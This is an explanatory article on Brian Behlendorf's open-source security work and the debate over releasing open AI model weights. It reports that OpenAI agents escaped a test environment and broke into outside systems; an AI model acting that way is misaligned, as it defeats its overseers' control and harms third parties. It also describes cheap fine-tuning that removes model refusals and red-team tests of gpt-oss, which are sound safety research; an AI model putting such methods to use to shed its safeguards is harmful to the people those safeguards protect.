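# Brian Behlendorf on open-source AI and software security

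## Behlendorf's career and open-source software security

Brian Behlendorf (born 1973) is an American programmer and executive who helped start the Apache web server, one of the programs on which the early web ran. From October 2021 he led the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which companies had set up a year earlier to make open-source software safer. Two months into the job he faced Log4Shell, a critical flaw in free code that firms all over the world were using, often without knowing it. By early 2024 he was chief AI strategist at the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that houses OpenSSF. He also signed Mozilla's 2023 statement on AI safety and openness, and co-wrote a framework for describing how open an AI model is.

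Open-source software is code that anyone may use, study, change and share under its licence. Maintainers look after a project and decide which changes go in. By a common industry estimate, open-source code makes up 70 to 90 percent of a modern application, including closed products that companies sell.

In AI, a foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many uses. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determine what the model does. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer has also published the training data and code. Open-weight models only partly resemble open-source software, because nobody can read weights line by line the way a programmer can read source code.

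### Apache and the method behind it

In 1994 Behlendorf was helping to build HotWired, the website of *Wired* magazine, which wanted its readers to register. The most common web server then, the program that sends pages to browsers, came from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois and could not handle registration. Its code was open, so he patched it. Other programmers were patching the same server for their own reasons. He and a colleague, Cliff Skolnick, started a mailing list to pool the changes, and by the end of February 1995 eight core contributors had begun a fork, a separate version to develop themselves. They eventually rewrote the whole program. The group incorporated as the Apache Software Foundation in 1999, with Behlendorf as president for its first three years.

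In TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023), Behlendorf said that nobody had ever paid him directly for open-source work, and that most people did it because their jobs indirectly required it. Competing companies need the same web server and save money by sharing its cost. They work on the code in public, where a rival's engineer can spot a mistake.

Open-source contributors add the features they need and fix the bugs that bother them. Checking a stranger's old code for security holes seldom helps the person who does it and is hard to justify to a manager, as Behlendorf (2023) told developers at FOSDEM, a conference in Brussels. An old saying among programmers is that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. He thought it left out the number of eyeballs per line of code, which he considered too low even in some of the best-supported projects.

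He later moved from writing such software to persuading large institutions to rely on it. He advised the White House in 2009 and 2010, was chief technology officer of the World Economic Forum, and from 2016 ran Hyperledger, the Linux Foundation's blockchain project. He said in Help Net Security's *Enhancing open source security* that, over those years, executives and officials went from asking "Can we use this?" about open source to asking "Can we trust this?" and then "How do we manage the risk?"

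The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments* (2021) announced Behlendorf as OpenSSF's general manager on 13 October 2021. In May 2023, Omkhar Arasaratnam, a former Google Cloud engineer, took over that job and Behlendorf became OpenSSF's chief technology officer. Some biographies still list him in that role, but he soon moved on. Two profiles, the World Economic Forum's *Brian Behlendorf* and Constellation Research's *Brian Behlendorf*, list him as chief AI strategist at the Linux Foundation and chief technology officer of the OpenWallet Foundation, a sister project for digital-wallet software. Both profiles are undated, so they are better evidence of where he went after OpenSSF than of where he works in late 2026.

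### Log4Shell

Programs keep logs of what they do so that engineers can later work out what went wrong. Log4j is a library, or ready-made component, that writes logs for Java programs. Much of the text in a log comes from outside the program, such as a name someone typed into a form. Log4j scanned that text for special codes and acted on them. Years earlier, a company had contributed a feature that let such a code trigger a lookup on a directory server while Log4j was writing the log. The company then gradually stopped taking part in the project. According to Behlendorf, the remaining developers kept the feature because few people ever reported bugs in it.

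An attacker could exploit Log4j by sending a program a line of text containing a lookup code that pointed to the attacker's own server. When the program logged the line, Log4j acted on the code and fetched what the server offered, and the program ran it. The attacker could then run commands on the machine. This required no password, only a field whose contents were logged, which nearly every program has. Hundreds of millions of devices were vulnerable, according to a 2024 feature in Gizmodo.

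A researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately to Apache on 24 November 2021, and it became public in December. Three more flaws in the same library emerged over roughly six weeks. Each required another patch and another round of updates over the winter holidays.

Firms had to find their copies of Log4j before they could patch them, and many had no way to do this. They had not chosen the library themselves; it came inside products they had bought, or inside components of other components, often packed into a larger Java archive where a search by file name would miss it. Some firms announced that they were safe because they ran version 1, though it had received no updates for five years. Corporate lawyers wrote to the Log4j developers, with whom their companies had no relationship, demanding signed confirmation that the holes in the companies' own systems were closed.

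Behlendorf and Amir Montazery of OSTIF, a body that arranges security audits, later estimated that an outside review of Log4j would have cost $50,000 to $100,000 and found all four flaws. The fixes and an orderly disclosure would have cost as much again, bringing the total to $200,000 at most. Spending that much on each of the 200 most critical and risky projects would take $40 million a year, and Behlendorf bet that it would more likely than not prevent the next Log4Shell.

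The wager depends on his guess that each project on the list has a better than 1 percent chance of containing such a flaw. If the chances are independent, 200 projects at 1 percent each give about an 87 percent chance that at least one contains a flaw. But the reviewers would still have to find it, and the next disaster would have to come from a project on the list. A US government panel that investigated the episode concluded that a focused review could have caught the dangerous feature, though that is easier to conclude once everyone knows which feature to look at.

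### The mobilization plan

On 13 January 2022 the White House's National Security Council met with technology companies and open-source organisations to discuss how to prevent a repeat. The talks produced three goals: reduce flaws in new code, improve ways of finding and fixing remaining flaws, and get fixes to users faster. OpenSSF's *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022), released at a second summit on 12 May, turned these goals into ten streams of work, each with a budget.

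| Stream | Aim | Year 1 ($M) | Year 2 ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Courses and certificates in secure coding | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Risk dashboard | Public risk measures for 10,000 components | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Digital signing | Compatible signing in 1,000 of the top 10,000 projects | 13 | 4 |
| Memory-safe languages | Rewrites of critical parts in languages that prevent common memory errors | 5.5 | 2 |
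| Incident response | 30 to 40 experts on call for projects in a crisis | 2.75 | 3 |
| Scanning | Tools and paid experts to help maintainers find flaws | 15 | 11 |
| Code reviews | 50 projects in the first year, then up to 200 a year | 11 | 42 |
| Data sharing | Better knowledge of which components matter most | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| Software inventories | Support for inventories in common development tools | 3.2 | not set |
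| Build and distribution | Stronger security in the ten most critical systems | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Total | | 68.4 | 79.5 |

Small groups of specialists wrote the plan in a few weeks, and OpenSSF gave the totals a margin of error of 50 percent in either direction. The familiar figure of $150 million over two years could therefore mean about $75 million to $220 million. The second-year total also excludes the inventories and a one-time $10 million push on signing that appears elsewhere in the plan. Most of the money was for staff, budgeted at a flat $300,000 a year per technical post.

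Every stream followed the principle that money should make maintainers' work easier, and Behlendorf has held to it since. OpenSSF warned that rules that added to maintainers' burdens or legal liability would be hard to get adopted and might hold back open source altogether.

### The testimony to Congress

The day before the plan's release, on 11 May 2022, Behlendorf appeared before two subcommittees of the House science committee. His written testimony for OpenSSF (2022) contained six proposals, all with counterparts in the plan:

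- teach developers the basics of security, which few of them ever study;
- pay for the computing needed to measure risk across the top 10,000 or even 100,000 projects;
- encourage digital signing of software;
- give grants for rewriting critical code in memory-safe languages;
- fund outside code reviews of the leading projects;
- build security checks into the tools that developers already use to assemble and distribute code.

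He estimated that a review costs $150,000 to $250,000 on average and suggested covering either the top 100 projects every other year or 200 projects every year. The larger option would cost $30 million to $50 million annually, in line with the plan's $42 million. He expected little from any one of the six alone. He also admitted that progress was hard to show because the field had no clear measure of software risk.

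Several of the proposals depend on running services, such as one that issues signing keys. Where the open-source community was already building such a service, Behlendorf wanted the government to support it with grants, as any other big user might, rather than set up a rival. He asked agencies that paid for audits or fixes to share the results with the project quickly so that everyone benefited. He also asked agencies to let their technical staff contribute to the security teams of projects they relied on.

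At a House hearing, Jay Obernolte, the senior Republican on one of the subcommittees, raised the standard objection to open code, that attackers can read it too. According to the official record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Securing the Digital Commons* (2023), Behlendorf had more trust in a package whose many holes had been found and quickly fixed than in one with no known holes, because all substantial software has defects and a clean record usually means that nobody has looked. That is a good reason to prefer a busy project to a neglected one, but it helps much less with the many small components that, as he told the same hearing, too few people are watching.

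### What signing, SLSA and inventories each do

Three of the tools in the testimony sound alike but deal with separate failures.

Digital signing helps users detect counterfeit software. An attacker may upload a malicious package under a name one letter away from a popular one, or break into the site that distributes the real one. A signature is a cryptographic mark that shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. Older methods required developers to guard a secret key for years, and few did. With sigstore, a free service under OpenSSF, a developer proves their identity, receives a short-lived key and signs the file. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log.

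SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") covers the build, the step that turns source code into a program ready to run. An intruder in the build system can add code that appears nowhere in the source. Something similar happened at the software company SolarWinds, whose customers installed updates carrying malware for months before anyone noticed. SLSA defines levels of assurance about which source went into a file, which system built it, and how hard it would have been to tamper with the build or forge the record of it.

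The third tool is the software bill of materials, or SBOM, which lists every component in a product, like the ingredients on a food packet. In the scramble of December 2021, a firm with an SBOM for each of its products could have searched them for Log4j instead of writing to strangers. Companies first used SBOMs to keep track of licences. Demand for them as a security tool grew after a presidential order in May 2021 pushed federal suppliers towards them.

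None of the three would have prevented Log4Shell. The faulty versions of Log4j were genuine releases with the dangerous feature visible in the source, so they could have had valid signatures and perfect build records. Only someone reading the code with attackers in mind could have caught the problem, and code review was the most expensive item in the plan's second year. Signing also shows only who published a file, which doesn't help when the publisher is the attacker. In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer noticed a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many operating systems. The tired original maintainer had handed over responsibility to the contributor behind it, known as "Jia Tan".

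### What became of the plan

The Linux Foundation (2022) announced that six companies (Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware) had pledged more than $30 million at the May summit. The rest of the $150 million never came. In early 2023 Behlendorf told TechTarget that the $150 million had been meant as "true north", something like an entrepreneur's first business plan, and that the $30 million had been pledges, not cash. He had hoped that insurers that cover cyberattacks would contribute. At FOSDEM he said that even the governments most interested in the plan had yet to put money into it, and he compared its cost with the $700 million that Equifax, the credit bureau, had to pay after a breach due partly to unpatched open-source code.

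OpenSSF's *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023* (2023) blamed "headwinds" and listed the progress made despite them. About 20,000 developers had enrolled in its security courses. Sigstore had opened for general use in October 2022, and its log held over 32 million entries from some 17,000 projects. Version 1.0 of SLSA came out in April 2023, and npm, the main library of JavaScript packages, adopted it. Alpha-Omega, a separately funded project, had $12.5 million from corporate sponsors. It pays for security staff at important open-source foundations and searches for new flaws.

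These are real results, but sigstore, SLSA and Alpha-Omega all existed before the plan, so it is hard to say how much the plan added. The parts that needed new money made less progress. The incident response team was still a proposal and the dashboard still a prototype. The target for code reviews had been 50 projects in the first year, but the brief listed only six.

Some critics doubted the remedies more than the budget. Dan Lorenc, who runs the supply-chain security company Chainguard, told Gizmodo that SBOMs are a useful inventory but do not fix bugs or stop attackers. In the same article, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that companies have no incentive to build secure software. The article also cited Matthew Hodgson, co-founder of the Matrix messaging protocol, who wants governments to fund open source as they fund roads. At FOSDEM, an audience member objected that paying developers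 to work on security would pull them away from other work. Behlendorf replied that many already wanted to do open-source work but could not afford to, and that the money would also bring in professional auditors.

Behlendorf himself had supplied the best evidence that money alone would not be enough. The security company Trellix had found 61,000 projects that used a standard Python module unsafely, and had written and submitted a fix for each one. After a month and a half, about 1,000 had accepted. Behlendorf called this a problem of culture and incentives, and proposed using "carrots, defaults and sticks", in that order, as had been done to spread encryption on the web. He said small rewards, such as a padlock in the browser bar, got encryption to about 15 percent of traffic, and free, automatic certificates raised it to about 75 percent. Browser makers began penalizing the remaining sites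 with warnings only after that. He objected that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as drafted at the time, went straight to sticks by imposing duties on people merely for publishing code. Doctorow's point still holds, since a company that can ignore the carrots without penalty will probably keep ignoring them.

Funding has continued on a smaller scale. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, about a twelfth of the amount proposed in the plan. The donors included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

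Behlendorf doubts that a single burst of spending could fix open-source security. In a keynote at a cloud-security conference in Seattle in February 2023, he said that software ought to carry an expiry date because its security gets worse with time. The code stays the same while attackers learn new techniques and the components inside it go out of date. At FOSDEM he quoted an industry survey in which 85 percent of code bases contained open-source parts more than four years out of date. In the Seattle talk, which SiliconANGLE's *AI threats and open-source vulnerabilities top host of security issues* (2023) reported, he also named AI as a new source of trouble for open-source projects. He worried about automated messages that trick maintainers and about fake contributors, run by AI, that plant back doors in the code.

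## The case for open AI models

Despite his worries about AI, Behlendorf did not turn against open models. In October 2023, eight months after the Seattle talk, he signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which ends by calling openness "an antidote, not a poison". The next year he co-wrote a paper on what openness in AI consists of. Little of the case for open models is in his own words, so it helps to distinguish what he signed and co-wrote from the views of organisations he has worked with.

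### The 2023 statement

In the autumn of 2023, as governments and AI companies prepared for the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, some researchers were arguing that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models. On the eve of the summit, Camille François of Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics drafted the statement with Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, according to the institute's post *Openness as Antidote*.

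The statement drew 1,821 signatures. Behlendorf is 22nd on the list, with the Linux Foundation as his affiliation. Other early names include the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. The list also includes people from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, companies that released or hosted open models and stood to lose from limits on them. Behlendorf may have been closer to the organisers than most signatories, since the undated Constellation Research profile lists him as a Mozilla Foundation board member.

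The signatories accept that criminals can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They reply that both things happen with closed technology too, and that in the past public access and scrutiny have made technology safer. They then give three reasons for openness:

- **Independent research.** A company that keeps its weights private decides who may test its model and how. Researchers with their own copy can look inside it or retrain it without asking, and can publish results the company dislikes.
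- **Public scrutiny.** Regulators need tools for monitoring large AI systems, and it is awkward if they have to get those tools from the companies they are monitoring.
- **Lower barriers to entry.** A new firm can start from an existing model instead of paying to train one. The signatories feared that badly designed regulation would concentrate power in a few companies.

The signatories rejected the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect society from AI, but someone could reject that idea and still want to keep some models closed. They acknowledged disagreeing about how developers should manage and release open models, and they asked for "a spectrum of approaches". Behlendorf's signature is therefore good evidence that he considers openness essential to AI safety, but not that he would publish the weights of every model.

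### The argument from open-source history

The statement is less than a page long and relies heavily on the claim that history favours openness. Mozilla gave the history in May 2024 in *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, a report on a meeting that Behlendorf attended.

One argument for open AI models is that they let people share costs. Open-source software gave everyone common building blocks, as Apache did for the web, and Mozilla cited an estimate that this software is worth over $8 trillion. Training a large model costs far more than writing a web server, so sharing a model could save more. Open models could also reach people whom no company would serve for profit. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal.

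Mozilla also argued that open code makes bugs easier to find and fix. With open models, the extra reviewers would look for biases or ways around a safeguard. Behlendorf's remarks at FOSDEM about too few people reading each line of code also apply to models, because publishing a model lets strangers review it but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

Mozilla cited the United States' limits on exports of strong encryption in the 1990s as an example of a restriction that backfired. Browser makers shipped versions with weaker encryption abroad, which left ordinary users less protected, even though the mathematics was available to anyone who wanted it. The comparison may favour openness too much, since encryption is mainly defensive, while a capable AI model can help attackers as readily as defenders.

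The freedom to leave a supplier may be the most practical benefit. Customers of a closed model depend on one company's servers, prices and rules, and lose the model if the company withdraws it. Someone with the weights can run the model on their own machines or choose among hosting companies, as the Open Source Initiative (OSI) points out in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). The OSI is the non-profit that maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software.

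An incident in July 2026 showed why open models can matter for security. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Columbia IGP reports that Hugging Face could not work out the extent of the break-in, or contain it, with closed models from American labs, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. The same month, Behlendorf's organisation, the Linux Foundation, joined an alliance led by NVIDIA. The foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) makes a similar case, that open models and tools give defenders more visibility and control. This is the foundation's position, and Behlendorf's name is not attached to it.

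The programmers who forked the NCSA server in 1995 needed little more than time to continue without NCSA. Users of an open-weight model can keep the copy they have, but few could afford to train its successor. This makes it harder to leave a supplier and seriously limits how far open models can lower barriers to entry. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes open source as a productive compromise between community ideals and company interests, one that is breaking down for the largest AI models.

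Behlendorf discussed some of this history in *The Evolution of AI From Information Challenges to Overload With Brian Behlendorf*, a 47-minute podcast released on 8 May 2024 by the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk. According to its published description, he and the hosts talked about the early internet, its later shift towards centralisation, and the openness of AI models. Because the problem has shifted from finding information to having too much of it, he also gave his views on establishing identity and building trust in AI models. About ten minutes covered the role of open-source software. The description doesn't give his conclusions, so it adds little about which models he thinks developers should release.

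### The Columbia framework

Mozilla reported on a meeting held on 29 February 2024, to which it and Columbia had invited more than 40 researchers, company staff and campaigners to discuss what "open" should mean in AI. That May, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) set out a way to describe openness in AI. Behlendorf is one of its 16 authors, but the paper does not record who wrote which part.

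The paper begins with the difficulty of deciding what counts as a model's source code. Programmers change ordinary software by editing its source, which a compiler then turns into something a machine can run. Training a model is a little like compiling, which would make the training data the source. But developers often change a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples, and they don't need the original data for that. However, if some of the original data turns out to be fraudulent, there is no simple way to remove its influence without retraining the model.

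Basdevant and colleagues therefore describe each part separately. A model consists of data, code and weights. It runs on infrastructure, such as chips and cloud services, and a product built on it adds an interface and perhaps a filter to screen conversations. They call the whole arrangement a system. Any part of it may have documentation, a licence and safeguards, which they treat as attributes of the parts. They also match the parts with the benefits of opening them, of which these are the main ones:

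| Part or attribute | What opening it allows |
|---|---|
| Pre-training data, the mass of mostly web text a model first learns from | Researchers can look for bias, hate speech and low-quality material |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Outsiders can see how the developer specialised the model and taught it to refuse requests |
| Test data and prompts | Others can repeat the developer's tests exactly, which matters because even punctuation can change a score |
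| Training code | Others can retrain the model on different data and compare methods |
| Code for running the model | Developers can build the model into products and make it cheaper to run |
| Final weights | Anyone can adapt the model to other tasks and languages, and researchers can study its internal workings |
| Checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved during training | Researchers can follow how the model learns |
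| Safeguards | Testers can look for holes in filters and other protections |
| Documentation | Users can learn the intended uses, known weaknesses and computing cost |
| Licences | Users know what they may legally do |

Each part can also be open to a different degree. The paper draws on a scale by the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman, which has six levels of access, from least to most open: fully private, gradual or staged release, hosted access on the developer's own site, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable models, and full openness. Access can also vary within a level. For instance, a developer may let auditors in before the public or require people to register before downloading. The framework is mostly about systems whose weights people can at least download.

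Some benefits of openness depend on releasing several parts of an AI system. In *Technical Readout*, his summary of the meeting for Mozilla, Marda (2024) gave the example of reproducing research, which might take the code, the data and the weights. A scientist who needs all three may not consider a system open if its developer publishes only two. But someone who only wants to translate documents privately on a laptop doesn't need the training data.

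The benefits of openness are separate enough that rejecting one need not mean rejecting the others. Basdevant and colleagues note that openness could still help competition even if it does badly on security. This strengthens the general case for openness, but it would do little to reassure a government concerned only with security.

The authors argue that nobody can properly judge a model's safety without considering the context in which it is used. For example, a model asked to write an email telling bank customers to update their details cannot determine whether the request comes from the bank or a fraudster. The company running the service may know more about the user and can add filters or close an account.

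However, whoever downloads an open-weight model decides what to build around it, and a fraudster will leave out the filters. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that a malicious user can also cheaply undo the model's own safety training, and it lists what to do about this among the unresolved questions.

The paper does not set a minimum for calling a model open or recommend a level of openness for any kind of model. It also does not settle whether developers should release models in stages, whether someone should assess them first, or whether the most advanced ones should be open at all. The participants agreed that publishing weights does not necessarily make a model open source. The authors included Yann LeCun of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of OSI. OSI had publicly said that the licence for Meta's Llama 2 model was not open source, so a stricter paper would probably have lost one of the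 two as an author.

*Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, a new version of the 2024 paper, appeared in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine. It puts more stress on giving researchers, developers and policymakers a common vocabulary, and again avoids listing requirements. One co-author explained in Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* that the article treats openness as a gradient and judges safety at the level of the system. Both ideas were already in the 2024 paper, so the changes seem to be more in presentation than substance. Columbia IGP names François and LeCun as co-authors of the new version, but neither its post nor Mozilla's gives a complete list or mentions Behlendorf, so his co-authorship is certain only for the 2024 version.

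### Two kinds of open model

Two examples illustrate the framework. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a current model, mainly as weights. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released the first models in its Olmo family in February 2024, along with the full training data, the code for training and testing, the training logs and more than 500 checkpoints.

| What an outsider might want to do | Released mainly as weights (Kimi K3) | Released with data and code (Olmo) |
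|---|---|---|
| Run the model privately and keep the same version | Yes, with suitable hardware | Yes, with suitable hardware |
| Fine-tune it | Yes, within the licence | Yes |
| Test its behaviour and study its internal workings | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether test questions were in the training data | Only by looking for indirect signs | Yes, by searching the data |
| See what the developer filtered out before training | Only from the developer's account | Yes, from the code and data |
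| Find out when the model learned something | No | Yes, by comparing checkpoints |
| Check that the stated method produces such a model | No | Yes in principle, by repeating the training |
| Know that a product using it is safe | No | No |

Suppose Olmo and Kimi K3 both do well on a mathematics test. Anyone with the weights can rerun the test and confirm the scores. But if the questions and answers were in a model's training data, its score may show only that it memorized them. A researcher can check Olmo for this by searching its training data for the questions. For Kimi K3, the researcher can reword the questions and see whether the score falls, which is useful but much less conclusive.

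The Open Source Initiative gives an example of research that was possible only because Olmo's full training data and checkpoints were available. Researchers added new information to the training data and watched how the model memorised or forgot it. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on a new fact and test it afterwards, but without the original data they cannot be sure that the fact was new to the model, or compare the model's progress with its original training.

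Training data and code do not fully explain a model's behavior. No one can read all of a large model's training text, and finding a sentence in it does not prove that the sentence caused a particular answer. Repeating the training would be a better check on the developer's account, but it is expensive, and small differences between runs mean the new weights will rarely match the old ones exactly.

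Most prominent open models offer much less than Olmo. When Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, none included the information about training data that OSI asks for. By the measures in the same report, open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. People can therefore use and adapt models that are close to the best available, but must take much of the developer's account of the training on trust. Some developers disclose more. A public consortium in Switzerland, for example, released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

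Secrecy is only part of the reason. Marda reported that participants at the Columbia meeting thought the cost of data and the legal risks of sharing it might hold developers back more than any design decision. Some data is private, and much of the web is under copyright.

### A threshold and a set of classes

The Columbia framework describes openness but sets no requirements for it, so it cannot be used to decide whether a company may call its model open source. The question matters commercially. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, describes "openwashing", in which developers market models with restrictive licences as open source. Two other schemes set requirements, and Behlendorf is not known to have written either.

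The Open Source AI Definition, whose first full version the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published in October 2024, requires developers to release a model's weights, its code and either the training data or a sufficiently detailed account of it, on terms that preserve the freedoms open-source software gives its users. The OSI says Olmo meets the definition. A model released only as weights does not, however generous its licence. Because developers can describe the training data instead of releasing it, a model can qualify even if it was trained on material they cannot legally share, such as medical records, but outsiders may then have to rely on the developer's description.

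The Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation published in March 2024, sorts models into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the minimum needed to use a model. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds more of the code and tools behind it. Class I, "Open Science", requires every component under an open licence, from the datasets to the research paper. A model without its training code could reach Class III at best. Class I is stricter than OSI's threshold because it requires the datasets themselves, not just a description of them.

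The two schemes are compatible, and OSI built a 2024 draft of its definition on components from the Linux Foundation's list. A threshold suits a law or purchasing rule that needs a yes-or-no answer, while classes give a developer who has published the weights a reason to publish more. However, a company can advertise the lowest class as if it were the highest.

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) propose replacing the disputed label "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI", arguing that "open source" hides how much these systems differ. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the European Union go ahead even though the definition is unsettled. Under its proposal, projects would have to meet OSI's definition to get public funding, and would earn further rewards for greater openness under the Linux Foundation's framework.

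## The case against releasing model weights, and the dispute over rules

Most critics of open models address open release in general and don't name Behlendorf. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of the critics' case in the same autumn that he signed the Mozilla statement. Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had done a lot of good. But they thought the risks of releasing some near-future models might outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not publish the weights of those models, at least at first. They also looked for other ways to get the benefits, such as letting outside researchers study a model without giving them a copy.

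Critics in 2026 mostly want something similar, and the dispute is about the most capable models. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. In the company's July 2026 position on open weights, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours both openness wherever someone can manage the risks and public spending on preparedness.

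### Nobody can recall a copy

A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict it or switch it off for everyone. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual wrongdoers, but that developers cannot make users adopt a corrected version. Licences and sign-up forms do not help much either. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta meant only for approved researchers but which soon leaked to the public.

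Apache could not recall the faulty copies of Log4j either. It could only publish a patch and hope that people installed it. But the people who had those copies were the potential victims and wanted the patch, whereas someone with a copy of a dangerous model may be the attacker, who will keep the old version.

Defenders of open models reply that closed models can also be stolen, and that honest users benefit from having a model that cannot be withdrawn. Forlini (2026) recounts in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns. A critic can point out that no government could have done this to an open-weight model, but a customer who had built a product on Fable 5 might see that as a very good reason to use one.

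### What strangers can find in a set of weights

An experienced reviewer could have found the dangerous feature in Log4j by reading the source code, but would see only billions of numbers in a model's weights. Testers have to run the model and watch what it does, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, accept the part of the "many eyeballs" argument that says outsiders can test an open model and report what they find. But someone who finds a bug in open-source software can often work out why it is there and how to prevent it, while someone with only a model's weights largely has to guess. For example, a model may overuse the word "delve" because its training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the data.

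Open-weight models are also harder to repair than open-source software. A programmer who fixes Apache can send the change to the maintainers, and everyone gets it in the next release. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot contribute to a model this way because they cannot predict how a change to the weights will affect its other behaviour. They can fine-tune their own copy, but must redo the work when the developer releases a new model. An engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3 without Meta's training data, whereas Behlendorf and his colleagues were able to replace the NCSA server because they had its source code.

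These objections are strongest against models released only as weights, and many of them don't apply to a release like Olmo. Closed models give outside reviewers even less to work with, and once companies retire them, earlier experiments can't be repeated, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. So open weights probably help people find flaws, but open-source software is a poor guide to how quickly anyone will fix them.

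### Safeguards that users can remove

Anyone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and Nobel and colleagues put the cost at less than $200 for a determined wrongdoer. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so a less skilled user can download one instead.

Users also find wordings that get past the safeguards on closed models, and some companies let customers fine-tune these models, which can weaken the refusals. But a company that runs its own model can watch for abuse and respond to it, while the developer of an open-weight model usually cannot see who is using it.

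The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. A closed model can be tested more leniently, with its safeguards running. An open model would therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

### The marginal-risk reply

Kapoor and colleagues ask how much risk an open model adds to what closed models and existing tools already allow. They call this its marginal risk. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. Their method has six steps, which they applied to sexual images of real people made without consent:

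| Step | Findings for sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| Assess the risk without open models | Photoshop had long made this possible, and people had used one earlier bot to make over 100,000 images |
| Assess existing defences | Platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removals |
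| Look for added risk | People can adapt open models to particular victims, and non-experts can then use the adapted versions |
| Ask how easily society can respond | The models run on phones and laptops, so nobody can stop them spreading, but platforms can act against adapted versions and the images |
| State the uncertainties | Better safeguards in new models will not affect old copies, and images can spread through encrypted services |

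They concluded that open models added considerable risk here and that there were already real victims. They considered the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. But they wrote that in February 2024, and they assumed that defenders would keep the better tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. AI's hacking skills have improved so much since then that someone would need to redo the analysis.

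Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found gaps in six, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. The gaps did not make those studies wrong, but the studies had not shown that open models made misuse worse. Basdevant and colleagues, including Behlendorf, summarised the six steps in their paper on openness. They did not necessarily endorse the steps, so it is unclear how far Behlendorf accepts this reply to the critics.

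Measuring marginal risk is sensible, but people often can't do it until after a release, when it is too late to take the model back. The method also doesn't determine how much added risk is worth accepting for the benefits, or account for dangers nobody has thought of yet, as its authors acknowledge.

### Two tests from 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and it then refused almost none while keeping its general ability. They trained other versions further in biology, with access to the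 web, or in hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1, an open model already available. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test. Without hints, it completed none of the exercises on simulated networks. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even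 the altered model did not reach High in either field.

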